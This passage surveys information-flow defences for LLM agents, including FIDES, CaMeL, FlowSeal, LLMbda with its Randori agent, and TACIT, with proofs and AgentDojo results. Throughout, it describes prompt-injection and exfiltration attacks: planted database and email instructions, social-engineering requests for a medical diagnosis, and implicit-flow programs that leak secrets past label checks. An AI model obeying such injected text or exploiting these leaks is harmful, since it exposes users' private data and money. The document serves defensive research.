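The permitted-reader policy concerns secrecy. Suppose an email's permitted readers are its sender and recipients, and Ana received only two of the three emails being summarized. The summary depends on all three, so Ana isn't one of its permitted readers, and the policy by itself would block sending it to her.

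Costa and colleagues combined the two policies for messages in their tests. FIDES sends a message if all its recipients may read the contents and it contains no untrusted link. It also sends a message that fails this check if untrusted data didn't influence the choice of tool. Ana gets her summary because the user asked for it. This is a form of robust declassification, in which the user can decide to reveal a secret but an attacker can't make the assistant reveal it.

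The rule for payments in those tests was weaker than the full trusted-action policy because it checked the choice of tool but ignored the labels on the arguments. If a user asked the assistant to pay an invoice and the quarantined model took the account number from a stranger's email, FIDES would make the payment, just as Willison's pattern would send Bob's document to the wrong address. The full policy would block that payment, but it would also block payment of every genuine invoice whose details arrived by email, unless a validator endorsed those details.

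### Explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues prove a guarantee for secrets called explicit secrecy. It is weaker than noninterference, which compares what an agent does when it starts with different secrets. Explicit secrecy holds if the steps the agent performed in one run would have produced the same public results from different secrets.

Let d₁ and d₂ be two states of the stored data, and write d₁ ∼ d₂ if they agree on everything public. Let g be the combined effect on that data of the steps in a run so far. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every such g,

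d₁ ∼ d₂  ⟹  g(d₁) ∼ g(d₂)

Suppose a bank balance is 12,000 euros and a tool copies it to a public web page. If the balance were 8,000 euros, the same step would put a different number on the page, so the agent violates explicit secrecy.

Suppose an agent sends a stranger the word "thanks" if the balance is above 10,000, and otherwise sends nothing. The balance is 12,000, so the agent sends the word. Repeating that same step with a balance of 8,000 would send the same word, so the step satisfies explicit secrecy. But the stranger can infer from the message that the balance is above 10,000. The definition doesn't count this leak because it holds g fixed, and the balance influenced which g the agent carried out.

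The definition also ignores timing and the length of network messages, and the proof assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input. Costa and colleagues accept these limits because the same compromise has been useful in other systems, such as TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones.

### FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. For the attack tests, they used GPT-4o and injections written by an attacker who knows which tools the agent has. With no defence, the basic agent allowed 152 successful attacks. Tool filtering reduced this to 20. FIDES with its policies turned off allowed 21, because the model could still inspect hidden text and obey it. With the policies turned on, neither FIDES nor the basic agent allowed any.

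These counts exclude cases that the researchers judged harmless or outside the policies' scope. AgentDojo's automatic checks recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with policies. Some checks count an attack as successful when the agent requests a forbidden tool, even if the policy then blocks the call. Others count text that merely recommends a particular hotel, which FIDES doesn't try to prevent.

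Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so the labels also suited the benchmark. The result is good evidence that the policies stop attacks arriving through correctly labeled fields, but it doesn't show what happens when someone labels a field incorrectly.

The percentages of ordinary tasks completed, with no attack under way, show what variables add to a policy:

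| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, basic, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| o1, basic, no policies | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1, basic, with policies | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1, FIDES, with policies | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

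With policies enforced, FIDES completed on average 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points more when both used o1. The exception was travel, where FIDES did worse than the basic agent with GPT-4o. Many travel tools can run safely in an untrusted context, so the policies hardly affected the basic agent, while GPT-4o often misused FIDES's variables. Using o1 closed most of the gap.

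Many of the remaining failures were tasks that the policy blocks by design. Several banking tasks, for example, tell the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. In other cases, the model confused variable names or made an unnecessary call that tainted the context.

A trusted label is little evidence that a decision is good. In one successful run, the user asked the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. The model considered a large amount suspicious and changed the password without looking at the hidden description. The policy allowed this because no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

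### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's labels protect a single agent, but in many systems one agent now delegates work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, all using GPT-5.2. One coordinated the work, one read a database of job applicants, and one could send email and Slack messages. The researchers asked the system to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

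The first two agents treated the database's contents as untrusted, and their programs didn't change. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the untrusted label was lost when the coordinator put the summary into a sentence asking the third agent to send it. The third agent treated that sentence as the user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction as trusted text and wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

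Multi-CaMeL splits each request that one agent sends another into two parts. The first part contains instructions made up only of trusted text, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads. The second part contains the untrusted values with their labels, and the model receives only the names of those values.

On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The difference between the last two rates is small, and the attack through the job database is better evidence that the change to multi-CaMeL is necessary. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, although the loss was modest for the strongest models.

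### Labelling each part of an action

Labeling each argument covers only part of what happens when an agent acts. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) separates who may determine each field, who may determine the effect of the contents, and who may decide that the action happens.

Take a coding agent that reads the log of a failed software test. An attacker may have written part of the log, but the agent needs it to find the fault:

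| Part of the action | Can the log supply it? |
|---|---|
| The path of the file to repair | Yes, after a validator accepts it for that field |
| A quotation in a comment | Yes, as text that has no further effect |
| The tool, or a statement that someone has approved the change | No |
| The contents of the repair | Only if trusted code authorises that exact change |
| A decision to run the action again | No |

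A validated value can be used for one destination only. The path from the log can fill the field that names the file to repair, but the agent can't reuse it to choose which tests to run.

For the contents, the system authorises the effect of an edit instead of its text. The same edit can have different results in different versions of a project, so the authorisation records the version, the files and their contents before and after the edit. If any of these change after the check, the authorisation no longer matches and the action fails.

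The program must also hold a capability for each action. The system records the capability as used before it runs the action, so text in a log can't cause a second deployment even if it prompts the model to retry. Typed interfaces lack this protection and would accept the same valid payment repeatedly.

Santos-Grueiro compared the full design with simpler versions on 20 attacks. A version that tracked the origin of each argument rejected 12 attacks. A version with capabilities for individual fields, but no record of earlier calls, rejected 10. The full design rejected all 20 and allowed all six legitimate actions. The simpler versions are approximations built for the comparison, so these numbers don't measure CaMeL or FIDES.

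In 400 live coding episodes, no unauthorised field, effect or call got through, and the agent completed the task safely in 231. Of the rest, 73 failed because the program couldn't parse the model's output, 61 because the change had no authorisation, and 35 because an authorised change didn't complete the task. In another 720 episodes on AgentDojo, the protected runs also had no unauthorised actions. Agents completed 199 of those 720 episodes safely, but that total covers six defence settings, so it isn't a completion rate for the full system.

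In one adversarial test that offered open-weight models a choice, they proposed an unauthorised value in 196 of 300 cases. The gate stopped all 196, but it works only for tools that the program routes through it, and only if the policies and validators are correct.

### Private data without prompt injection

An attacker may also obtain a secret by making an ordinary request. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, study agents that hold one person's private data and deal with other people on that person's behalf. In their running example, an agent knows Mark's medical diagnosis, and his former wife, Emily, wants it. They describe three attacks:

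- Emily creates a shared page with a blank section and asks the agent to contribute its notes on Mark.
- She lists true and false statements about Mark and asks the agent to delete the false ones.
- She emails the agent to reply only with the word "completed", while a separate shared page asks for the details.

The second attack is an implicit flow of the kind explicit secrecy permits. The agent writes nothing about Mark, but the statements it leaves on the page reveal his diagnosis.

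FlowSeal, a defence by Shim and colleagues, has separate labels for the owner's private records, the agent's working memory and outside destinations. A taint tracker logs which private records the agent has read. A separate program intercepts every call that writes or shares anything, regardless of the agent's reasoning. It allows calls to recipients the owner trusts and blocks calls to recipients on a list of untrusted ones.

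Most recipients are on neither list, and for these FlowSeal uses another language model to compare the proposed output with the private records. This model doesn't receive the conversation, and it outputs only "safe" or "blocked".

The team used DeepSeek-V3.2 for the agent and compared FlowSeal with several defences that rely on prompts. One of them tells the model to follow a strict procedure for verifying identity and consent whenever it receives a request for information. The table gives the percentage of private items that leaked:

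| Attack | Strict consent prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared page with a blank section | 52.2 | 0.5 |
| Deleting false statements | 75.6 | 2.3 |
| Separate email and page | 43.8 | 2.2 |

The consent prompt fails because the model doesn't classify these tasks as requests for information, so it never starts the procedure. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% for the strict prompt and 75.9% for the best of the other defences. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack leaked 34.7% of private items past an existing privacy checker and none past FlowSeal.

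FlowSeal was less helpful when sharing was appropriate. When the owner was willing to consent, it disclosed the requested records 32.7% of the time, while the prompt-based defences did so 61.0% to 85.6% of the time. The agent asked for permission less often with FlowSeal.

In the FIDES algorithm that Costa and colleagues published, the program around the model checks every call. Shim and colleagues write that FIDES leaves policy enforcement to the model, which doesn't match this algorithm. FlowSeal itself depends on a model's judgement in a way that FIDES's policies don't, because its confidentiality theorem doesn't cover cases where the checker wrongly classifies an output as safe.

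This dependence on the checker is hard to remove. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with a rule that blocked every unknown recipient, leaks on the shared-page attack stayed low, at 1.3%, but the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. With a rule that allowed every unknown recipient, 24.9% of private items leaked. The checker also reads a proposed output that an outsider may have influenced. Because the researchers exclude prompt injection from their threat model, their tests don't show whether an attacker could put an instruction to the checker inside that output.

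FlowSeal, like the simple agent loop, treats anything written after the agent has read a secret as possibly derived from that secret. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists two designs that try to be more precise. NeuroTaint follows taint through the model as well as the surrounding program, and Agent-Sentry tracks whether untrusted sources influenced particular sensitive arguments.

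## What has been proved about labelled agents, and where did earlier designs leak?

A system that tracks labels at run time changes them only as code executes, so it can miss information that flows through code the program skips. Fenton described this problem in 1974. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found the same problem in CaMeL, then designed a language for agents and proved that the problem doesn't occur in it.

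### The branch that doesn't run

CaMeL blocks a program that tests a secret balance and sends an email inside the branch. But a program can also test the balance, change a variable, and decide later whether to send the email. CaMeL lets a variable's label change with its contents, and it raises the label only if the assignment runs. This program, simplified from the one that Garby and colleagues describe, takes advantage of that:

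```
tmp  = True                              # public
rich = True                              # public
if balance > 10000: tmp = False          # the test reads a secret
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(stranger, "rich!")
```

| Line | Balance is 12,000 | Balance is 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| `if balance > 10000: tmp = False` | Runs the assignment, so `tmp` is False and secret | Skips it, so `tmp` stays True and public |
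| `if tmp: rich = False` | Skips it, so `rich` stays True and public | Runs it, so `rich` is False and public |
| `if rich: send_email(...)` | Sends the email | Sends nothing |

In both runs, `rich` ends up holding the result of the secret test with a public label. The policy therefore allows the email, and the stranger learns whether the balance is above 10,000.

Denning traced the same steps through a three-line program of Fenton's, which copies a secret truth value into a public variable. She also split the program between two processes, one that sets the intermediate variable and one that reads it. The leak remains even if neither process can lower its own label, because the system discards the first process's label when it ends.

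Fenton, and separately Gat and Saal, proposed closing the gap by restoring a variable's old value and label at the end of a branch if its label rose inside that branch. In the example, `tmp` would go back to True, `rich` would always become False, and the stranger would never get an email. Denning proposed that a compiler find every variable a branch could change and insert instructions to raise those variables' labels whether or not the branch runs. Both `tmp` and `rich` would then be secret in either run.

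Austin and Flanagan's *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis* (2009) describes a check that suits languages such as JavaScript because it needs no compiler analysis. The check stops a program before it can change a public variable inside a secret branch. With a balance of 12,000, the example would stop at its first test. In *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (2009), they acknowledge that this check can leave a program stuck.

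Russo and Sabelfeld argue in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis* that once labels can change, purely run-time tracking must either miss some leaks or stop some programs that a static analysis would accept.

### Gaps outside the tracked code

CaMeL's second leak is in the ordinary Python loop that surrounds its interpreter and tries again when a program fails. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, but the loop doesn't track that dependence. Most information-flow systems tolerate a leak of about one bit each time a program runs. Here the loop can repeat the leak, so a series of attempts could reveal the whole secret. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes from one attempt to the next, but without a formal guarantee.

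Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL treats an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserts it into text. CaMeL had no soundness theorem to rule out such mistakes, and its designers called formalising the system a "crucial direction" for further work.

FIDES has a theorem for explicit secrecy, but it covers only one fixed agent loop. Garby and colleagues also object to letting yes-or-no answers past a policy, as FIDES can, because someone reviewing a run can't tell whether such an answer was the intended exception or a real leak.

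### A programming language with conversations

Their alternative, LLMbda, is a small programming language based on the lambda calculus, a notation in which programs are built from functions. It makes the conversation with a model part of the program's state and provides four operations on it:

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| `send` | Adds a message to the conversation |
| `recv` | Gets the model's response, adds it to the conversation and runs it as code |
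| `fork` | Runs part of the program on a copy of the conversation, then discards the copy |
| `clear` | Empties the conversation |

The response can be a plain value or a function that the program then calls. In one example, a program sends the model an explanation of the British postcode format once, then forks the conversation for each of three addresses, so each query includes the explanation but not the other addresses.

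With these operations, a programmer can write Willison's quarantined model in a few lines:

```
quarantine(prompt) =
    fork (
        clear;
        send prompt;
        recv
    )
```

The untrusted text goes into an empty copy of the conversation, and only the answer comes back, with its label. CaMeL and FIDES build this separation into their architecture, whereas an LLMbda program can use it where needed. *APPA* (2026) includes a theorem about a similar arrangement, in which an agent can run a risky call in a child branch so that the call restricts the child's label but not the parent's.

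Every value in LLMbda has a label, and the conversation's label is the join of the labels on everything the program has sent. When a response arrives, the interpreter runs it with the program-counter label, pc, set to the conversation's label. If the conversation includes a stranger's email, any code the model writes next, whatever it contains, runs as untrusted, and everything it computes is labelled untrusted too.

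The conversation can leak information through an untaken branch, just as `rich` did. LLMbda prevents this with a version of Austin and Flanagan's check:

```
        pc  ⊑  label(conversation)
  ---------------------------------------
   the program may send v, and the label
   becomes label(conversation) ⊔ label(v)
```

The message may raise the conversation's label, but the decision to send it may not. Take this program, in which `secret` is true:

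```
send "Remember this value: x = false"
if secret: send "Set x = true"
send "Give me the value of x"
```

After the first line, the conversation is public (L). Inside the branch, pc is secret (H), and H ⊑ L is false, so the interpreter stops the program. If it instead raised the conversation's label to H and carried on, the secret would still leak in runs where `secret` is false. The program would then skip the second message, the conversation would stay public, and the public answer "false" would reveal the secret. The programmer can avoid the stop by labelling the first message secret, which makes the conversation secret whether `secret` is true or false.

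This problem doesn't arise when the program sends a secret from code that isn't inside a branch that depends on a secret. The program sends the message whatever the secret is, so the label rises in every run.

### A reminder that an email tried to cancel

An LLMbda programmer writes policies as checks inside the tools. The `assert` instruction stops the program if a value's label is too restrictive. In one example, `send_email` requires the subject and body to be trusted but accepts an untrusted recipient.

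Garby and colleagues tried this on an example from the CaMeL paper, in which Alice asks her agent to send a reminder about a meeting. Her latest email, from Bob, contains injected text saying he has to cancel and asking for a cancellation note. A simple agent running on GPT-4o, with no policy on its email tool, read the email and sent the cancellation. A second agent, which wrote its whole program before opening the email, sent the reminder. Its program used `quarantine` to find Bob's address in the email, so the address was untrusted, but the program supplied the subject and body.

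The successful run is only one test, but the policy and the noninterference theorem together guarantee that injected text can't change the subject or body of any message that passes the check. They don't cover the recipient, so a different injection could still send Alice's reminder to somebody else.

### Noninterference with random responses

The theorem of Volpano and colleagues does not cover random choices or runs that never finish. A theorem about agents has to cover both, because a model's responses vary and a run gives no result if the program loops forever or the interpreter stops it.

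LLMbda's main theorem is termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. "Termination-insensitive" means that restricted data may affect whether a run finishes, but not what the run produces if it finishes.

Choose an observer who can read only data whose label may flow to m. Write s₀ ∼ₘ s₁ if two starting states look the same to that observer. Let μ₀(q) be the probability that a run from s₀ finishes with the visible result q, and define μ₁(q) in the same way for s₁. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance of getting no result. The theorem states that if s₀ ∼ₘ s₁, there is a single function ω such that, for every q,

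μ₀(q) ≤ ω(q)  and  μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q),  with  Σ ω(q) ≤ 1

For example, here are the chances of each public result for two programs that can read the secret balance:

| Program | Balance | "Yes" | "No" | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A | 12,000 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 8,000 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 12,000 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |

Program A meets the condition, with ω equal to 0.5 for each answer. The balance affects only whether the "no" runs finish. Program B fails because ω would have to be at least 0.8 for "yes" and 0.7 for "no", and these add up to 1.5. The theorem rules out programs like B in LLMbda.

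Garby and colleagues first tried a definition that compared only the runs that finish, but it turned out to be wrong. Program A would fail it, because half of its finished runs output "yes" with one balance and all of them do with the other.

The condition also limits how much a run can leak. The difference between the two sets of results, measured as half the sum of the differences in each result's probability, can't exceed the average chance of getting no result. For program A, both are 0.25. If a program always finishes, both are zero, and its public results don't depend on the secret.

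The theorem covers one run of the interpreter. Somebody who put LLMbda inside an untracked retry loop could still recreate CaMeL's second leak.

### Skipping the restricted parts

Garby and colleagues define a second way of running a program, with 76 rules, that they use only to prove the theorem. As soon as a label is too high for the observer, the interpreter abandons that part of the computation, substitutes an empty value and continues with the rest.

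The proof establishes three facts about it:

- Each visible result is at least as likely as in a normal run, because skipping a computation also skips any chance of getting stuck in it.
- Two starting states that look the same to the observer give exactly the same probabilities, because the skipping version never uses the data in which they differ.
- The probabilities add up to at most 1.

The skipping version's probabilities are therefore the ω that the theorem requires. In program A, skipping the step that depends on the balance leaves "yes" and "no" with probability 0.5 each.

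Smith and Alpízar used a similar argument in 2011 for a simpler language and proposed essentially the same definition of security. They deleted the restricted commands from the program's text and analysed what was left. This method doesn't work for an agent, because some of its code doesn't exist until the model writes it.

### Endorsing data without leaking secrets

Suppose an agent asks the quarantined model to sort an email into one of a few categories, then puts the category in the subject line of its reply. The category is untrusted, so `send_email` rejects it.

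LLMbda's `endorse` instruction relabels the category as trusted. The new label combines the trust label that the programmer asked for with the value's existing secrecy label, and then joins the result with pc. Endorsing an untrusted secret in a trusted, public part of the program gives

(T, L) ⊔ (T, H) = (T, H)

The value is now trusted but still secret. If untrusted code tries the same thing, pc is (U, L), and the result is

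(U, L) ⊔ (T, H) = (U, H)

The endorsement then has no effect, so an attacker can't get data endorsed just by persuading a model to write code that endorses it. But if a program has already endorsed the attacker's text and then puts it in a conversation that produces code, that code runs as trusted.

The soundness theorem of Volpano and colleagues does not hold for a language with an operator such as `endorse`, but Garby and colleagues keep part of their own guarantee by treating trust and secrecy as independent. They prove that secrets can leak into public results only through whether the program finishes, however it uses `endorse` and even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. With the roles of the two labels exchanged, the same theorem shows that an instruction that declassifies secrets leaves the guarantee about trust intact.

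There is no such guarantee about trust for a program that uses `endorse`, so the limits on what it may endorse matter a great deal.

### What Lean checks and what it takes for granted

Garby and colleagues wrote LLMbda in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The same Lean code defines the LLMbda language, contains the proofs of its theorems and runs the agents. They know of no earlier agent software in which machine-checked security theorems apply to the executable itself.

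Another theorem connects the interpreter to the probabilities in the security proof. Suppose a book lists in advance the model's response to every possible conversation, with each response drawn at random according to the model's probabilities. Given such a book, the interpreter is deterministic. By the theorem, when the book is random, the interpreter produces each result with exactly the probability that the language's definition assigns to it.

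*PerMIT* (2026), which protects an agent's long-term memory, also has theorems checked in Lean, but they are about a formal model of the system. Lean doesn't check that this formal model matches the paper's definitions, and some cases, such as tool calls that the system aborts, have only a proof on paper. One theorem would fail if the system sent certain acknowledgements to the protected model, because they would reveal that something had happened.

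LLMbda's proofs assume nothing about the model's intentions or competence. If a plan contains no endorsements, its tool calls have to pass the label checks even if an attacker controls the model that wrote it. But the guarantee depends on several things outside the proofs:

- **Labels and checks.** A developer has to label each data source correctly and put a check in every sensitive tool. If the developer labels a stranger's email as trusted, the theorem still holds but offers no protection.
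- **Tools.** LLMbda represents the outside world as a record inside the program, and tools as functions that change it. Garby and colleagues consider this a limitation, because real tools and data sources exist outside the program. In their tests, a layer of Python code copied the simulated bank account into LLMbda and copied the changes back.
- **The model service.** The proofs assume that the probabilities of a response depend only on the current conversation. A service that remembered text from a conversation the program had cleared would break this assumption. Lean also doesn't verify the code that sends requests over the network.

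### An agent that practises first

Garby and colleagues used LLMbda to build an agent called Randori. Like CaMeL, it has a privileged model write a program before reading any untrusted data. The first version often fails, so the agent has to try again. But inside LLMbda, an error message from a failed attempt could carry untrusted data back into the conversation, which would make every later program untrusted.

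Randori avoids this by having the model test its program on made-up data first. In these tests, `send_money` does nothing and `read_file` always returns the same placeholder text. The model can use the errors to correct its program, and no outside data enters the conversation. It then writes a final version, which Randori runs once on the real account. A failure at that point ends the task, so a retry can't repeat a payment.

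The privileged model may include `endorse` in its program. If the user asks it to pay a bill stored in a file, it can endorse the account number that the quarantined model will later extract. It decides to do this before anything in the file can influence it.

### Randori and CaMeL on banking tasks

The researchers tested Randori on AgentDojo's banking suite, which has 16 tasks and nine attacks for each task. They ran everything three times, giving 48 runs without attacks and 432 with attacks for each model. They also reran CaMeL with two of the three models, with its policies on and off. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the user's task:

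| Agent | Model | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0 | 65.0 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0 | 63.4 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6 | 59.5 |
| Randori without `endorse` | Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5 | 60.2 |
| Randori without `endorse` | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2 | 56.2 |
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7 | 71.1 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8 | 72.2 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5 | 30.0 |
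| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5 | 41.5 |

Some of CaMeL's attacked runs didn't finish, and its percentages leave those out.

Randori always enforces its labels, yet it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with no policies. The comparison is imprecise because it covers only 16 tasks. The 95% confidence intervals for the runs without attacks extend 19 to 27 percentage points in each direction.

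Randori also had disadvantages. The models had never seen LLMbda code, whereas CaMeL uses Python. LLMbda has no built-in way to recover from errors, and the practice phase doesn't reveal label violations, so a program can pass practice and then fail on the real account.

Attacks succeeded in two of Randori's 1,296 attacked runs. Both runs used GPT-5.2, with the same task and the same attack. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent endorsed the details and paid. Without the endorsement, `send_money` would have rejected the recipient, as it would reject one taken from a genuine bill. CaMeL's designers had seen this attack in their own tests and placed it outside their threat model.

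The total of 1,296 attacks overstates the evidence that the labels work. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that a program written for the user's task would be unlikely to contain. For example, a program that summarizes recent transactions doesn't need to send money. Writing the program first is usually enough to defeat these attacks, even without the labels. The other 47 combinations are a better test of the labels, and Randori resisted 421 of the 423 attacks in that group.

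Even the easier attacks sometimes worked against CaMeL with its policies off, and five succeeded in 622 completed runs. Two of the five were in a task where the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file precisely. The privileged model wrote a small interpreter with an instruction for each tool. This program was complete before the agent opened the file, but the file's contents could still determine which tools ran. With its policies on, CaMeL resisted all 588 attacks in completed runs, but when there were no attacks, it finished only 18 of the 48 tasks.

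Endorsement explains part of Randori's advantage over CaMeL with policies. Three of the 16 tasks require the agent to act on what it reads in a file, which the policies forbid unless the program endorses the contents. But even without `endorse`, Randori completed more tasks than CaMeL did with its policies on.

Randori's looser rules may explain some of the remaining difference. It implements only a subset of CaMeL's policies, and some of its checks are weaker. For instance, an immediate payment needs a trusted recipient, but a scheduled payment needs only a trusted amount. A file could therefore supply the recipient of a scheduled payment without endorsement, and the theorem wouldn't prevent this because the policy permits it. Garby and colleagues have not yet tested Randori with CaMeL's full policies or on AgentDojo's other suites.

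## Can a compiler check the programs an agent writes?

LLMbda checks labels while a program runs, so an agent may already have sent an email or moved money by the time a later step fails the check. A compiler could reject the whole program before it starts. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that does this. The agent's model writes short programs in Scala, a general-purpose language that Odersky designed, instead of requesting tools one at a time. TACIT runs a program only if the Scala compiler accepts its types. Otherwise the model gets the compiler's error messages and can try again.

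### Types that list what code can do

TACIT relies on types that record what code can do, whereas RLBox's types record where data came from. A program can open a file, run a command or contact a website only if it holds a capability, a value that permits that effect. Operating systems have used capabilities for decades, but check them only at run time. Scala 3's experimental capture checking lists capabilities in types so that the compiler can check them.

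Here are two functions that take text as input:

```
val out   = access("report.txt")           // a capability for one file
val save  = (s: String) => out.write(s)    // type: String ->{out} Unit
val count = (s: String) => s.length        // type: String -> Int
```

`Unit` means that `save` returns nothing useful. The braces in the type of `save` list the capabilities it may use, here `out`. The plain arrow in the type of `count` marks it as a pure function, which can't use any capability. The compiler works out these lists from the functions' code.

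The lists behave much like labels. A function with a short list can be used anywhere that allows a longer one, so `count` is acceptable wherever `save` is allowed to use `out`. A function that calls two others gets the union of their lists, which is a join.

Capture checking also stops a program from keeping a permission after it should have ended. An agent gets access to a directory by calling `requestFileSystem`, which creates a capability, runs a block of code with it and withdraws it when the block ends. This program tries to keep the access:

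```
val later = requestFileSystem("/data") {
    () => access("accounts.txt").read()    // error
}
```

The block returns a function that takes no inputs and would read the file only when called later. The function's type has to list the file-system capability, which exists only inside the block, so the compiler rejects the program.

### A wrapper for classified data

Suppose a company lets an agent read a confidential contract, and the agent's model runs on another company's servers. A sandbox can't keep the contract private, because the agent is allowed both to read the file and to contact its model, and it leaks the contract by sending the file's contents to the model.

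TACIT puts the contents of such files in a wrapper. The user marks certain paths as classified, and a program that reads a file there gets a `Classified[String]` instead of plain text. The wrapper's main method is:

```
class Classified[T]:
    def map[U](f: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

`T` is the type of the contents. The method `map` applies a function `f` to the contents and wraps the result, so anything derived from a secret stays secret. The plain arrow requires `f` to be pure, so `f` can count the contract's words or find a date in it, but it can't send the text anywhere.

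Summarising the contract requires a language model, so TACIT provides a second one through a function called `chat`. This model can run on the user's own computer, and its output is classified if its input is. This is a version of Willison's dual-model pattern in which only the model without tools may read the classified data.

The compiler accepts this program:

```
val summary = requestFileSystem("/data") {
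    val contract = readClassified("secret/contract.txt")
    chat("Summarise this contract", contract)
}
println(summary)
```

The block can return `summary`, a `Classified[String]`, because a wrapped value gives no access to the file system.

The next program is a simplified version of one that a model wrote during the tests:

```
requestFileSystem("/secrets") {
    val key = readClassified("/secrets/github.txt")
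    key.map { k => println(k) }            // error
}
```

If this code ran, the key would appear in the model's context. `println` needs a capability, here called `io`, so the function's type is `String ->{io} Unit`, but `map` requires `String -> Unit`. The compiler reports that `io` can't flow into an empty list of capabilities, and no part of the program runs. The compiler also rejected an attempt to write classified text to a file from inside `map`, for the same reason.

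A program can't branch on classified data outside `map`, just as Firefox can't branch on a tainted comparison. The program can branch on that data inside `map` because neither branch can have an outside effect. Cocoon, the Rust system, treats its marked blocks much like `map`.

The rule also blocks some harmless programs. A function that printed "started" before reading the contract would reveal nothing about the contract, but the compiler would still reject the function for using `io`.

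### Why TACIT bans casts and reflection

Capability lists offer no protection if code can remove entries from them. In C++, a programmer can strip RLBox's taint with `reinterpret_cast`, which is acceptable in RLBox because Firefox's programmers are trusted. TACIT can't rely on that trust because its programmer is a model that may be working for an attacker.

TACIT therefore compiles the model's code in a restricted subset of the language. Scala's *Safe Mode* gives the reasons for the main restrictions:

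- **Casts.** An unchecked cast could give `save` the type of a pure function, and the compiler would forget that it can write to a file.
- **Reflection.** A program can use reflection to find and call code by name at run time, when the compiler can no longer check which capabilities it uses.
- **Library calls.** An ordinary library function might write a file without asking for a capability. Safe code can call global functions only if they are safe themselves, which rules out Scala's standard print functions.

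Programmers can vouch for a library module by marking it `@assumeSafe`. For example, a mail module might show the user each message and send it only after the user agrees. The module can call an ordinary mail library, which the agent can't reach directly. The compiler doesn't check that the module is safe, so a reviewer has to examine it as carefully as they would an RLBox validator.

Safe mode doesn't ban exceptions, because errors such as division by zero can occur almost anywhere. A hostile function could put a secret in an error message, so TACIT catches exceptions at run time and turns them into ordinary values, which it can wrap like any other data. This can make mistakes hard to notice. In TACIT's version of AgentDojo, an error inside `map` looks like success to the model, and the user receives an empty answer. The model is instructed never to raise an exception there.

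The compiler's safe mode is recent. According to lampepfl's GitHub page for TACIT, an early version searched the model's code for forbidden patterns instead. A later version uses both safe mode and the pattern search by default.

### Two output channels

TACIT also has to show the user a secret without showing it to the model. When a program prints something, TACIT sends it through two channels. The normal channel goes into the model's context, and the secure channel goes only to the user. Ordinary values look the same on both, but a classified value appears in full on the secure channel and as `Classified(****)` on the normal one.

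This protection lasts from one turn of the conversation to the next. Suppose the user reads the contract's summary and asks how long it is. The variable `summary` still exists, so the model writes:

```
val length = summary.map(_.length)
println(length)
```

The user sees the number, while the model receives the same row of asterisks as before. The permission to read files has already expired because its block ended in the previous turn, but the wrapper does not expire when a block ends.

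The secure channel itself needs protection. Glama's *TACIT*, a copy of a later version of the project's README, describes the channel as a file that records classified values in plain text. The README's sample configuration puts this file in a directory that the agent may read. Unless TACIT protects the file in some other way, an agent with these settings could read the secrets.

### What TACIT trusts and what it leaves out

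Odersky and colleagues trust the Scala compiler, TACIT's library, the software that runs the compiled programs and the second model. They don't trust the agent's main model, the code it writes or anything it reads. The main model's label is untrusted (U) in the notation used earlier.

Users can add TACIT to existing agents such as Claude Code, but those agents have their own tools for reading files and running commands. According to the project's GitHub page, users should turn these tools off, because an agent could otherwise use them to bypass the compiler.

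TACIT is better at keeping secrets from leaking than at keeping untrusted text from influencing what an agent does. According to the later README, the wrapper "protects confidentiality, not integrity". An agent can wrap its own text and write it over a classified file, such as the list of keys that let someone log in to the computer. Administrators can prevent this by turning off writing to classified files. More generally, injected text can lead the model to write any program its capabilities allow. If the mail assistant read the stranger's email as plain text and had permission to make payments, a program that paid the stranger 900 euros would compile.

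Odersky and colleagues exclude three other kinds of failure:

- **Wrong answers.** A program can have correct types and still summarise the wrong contract.
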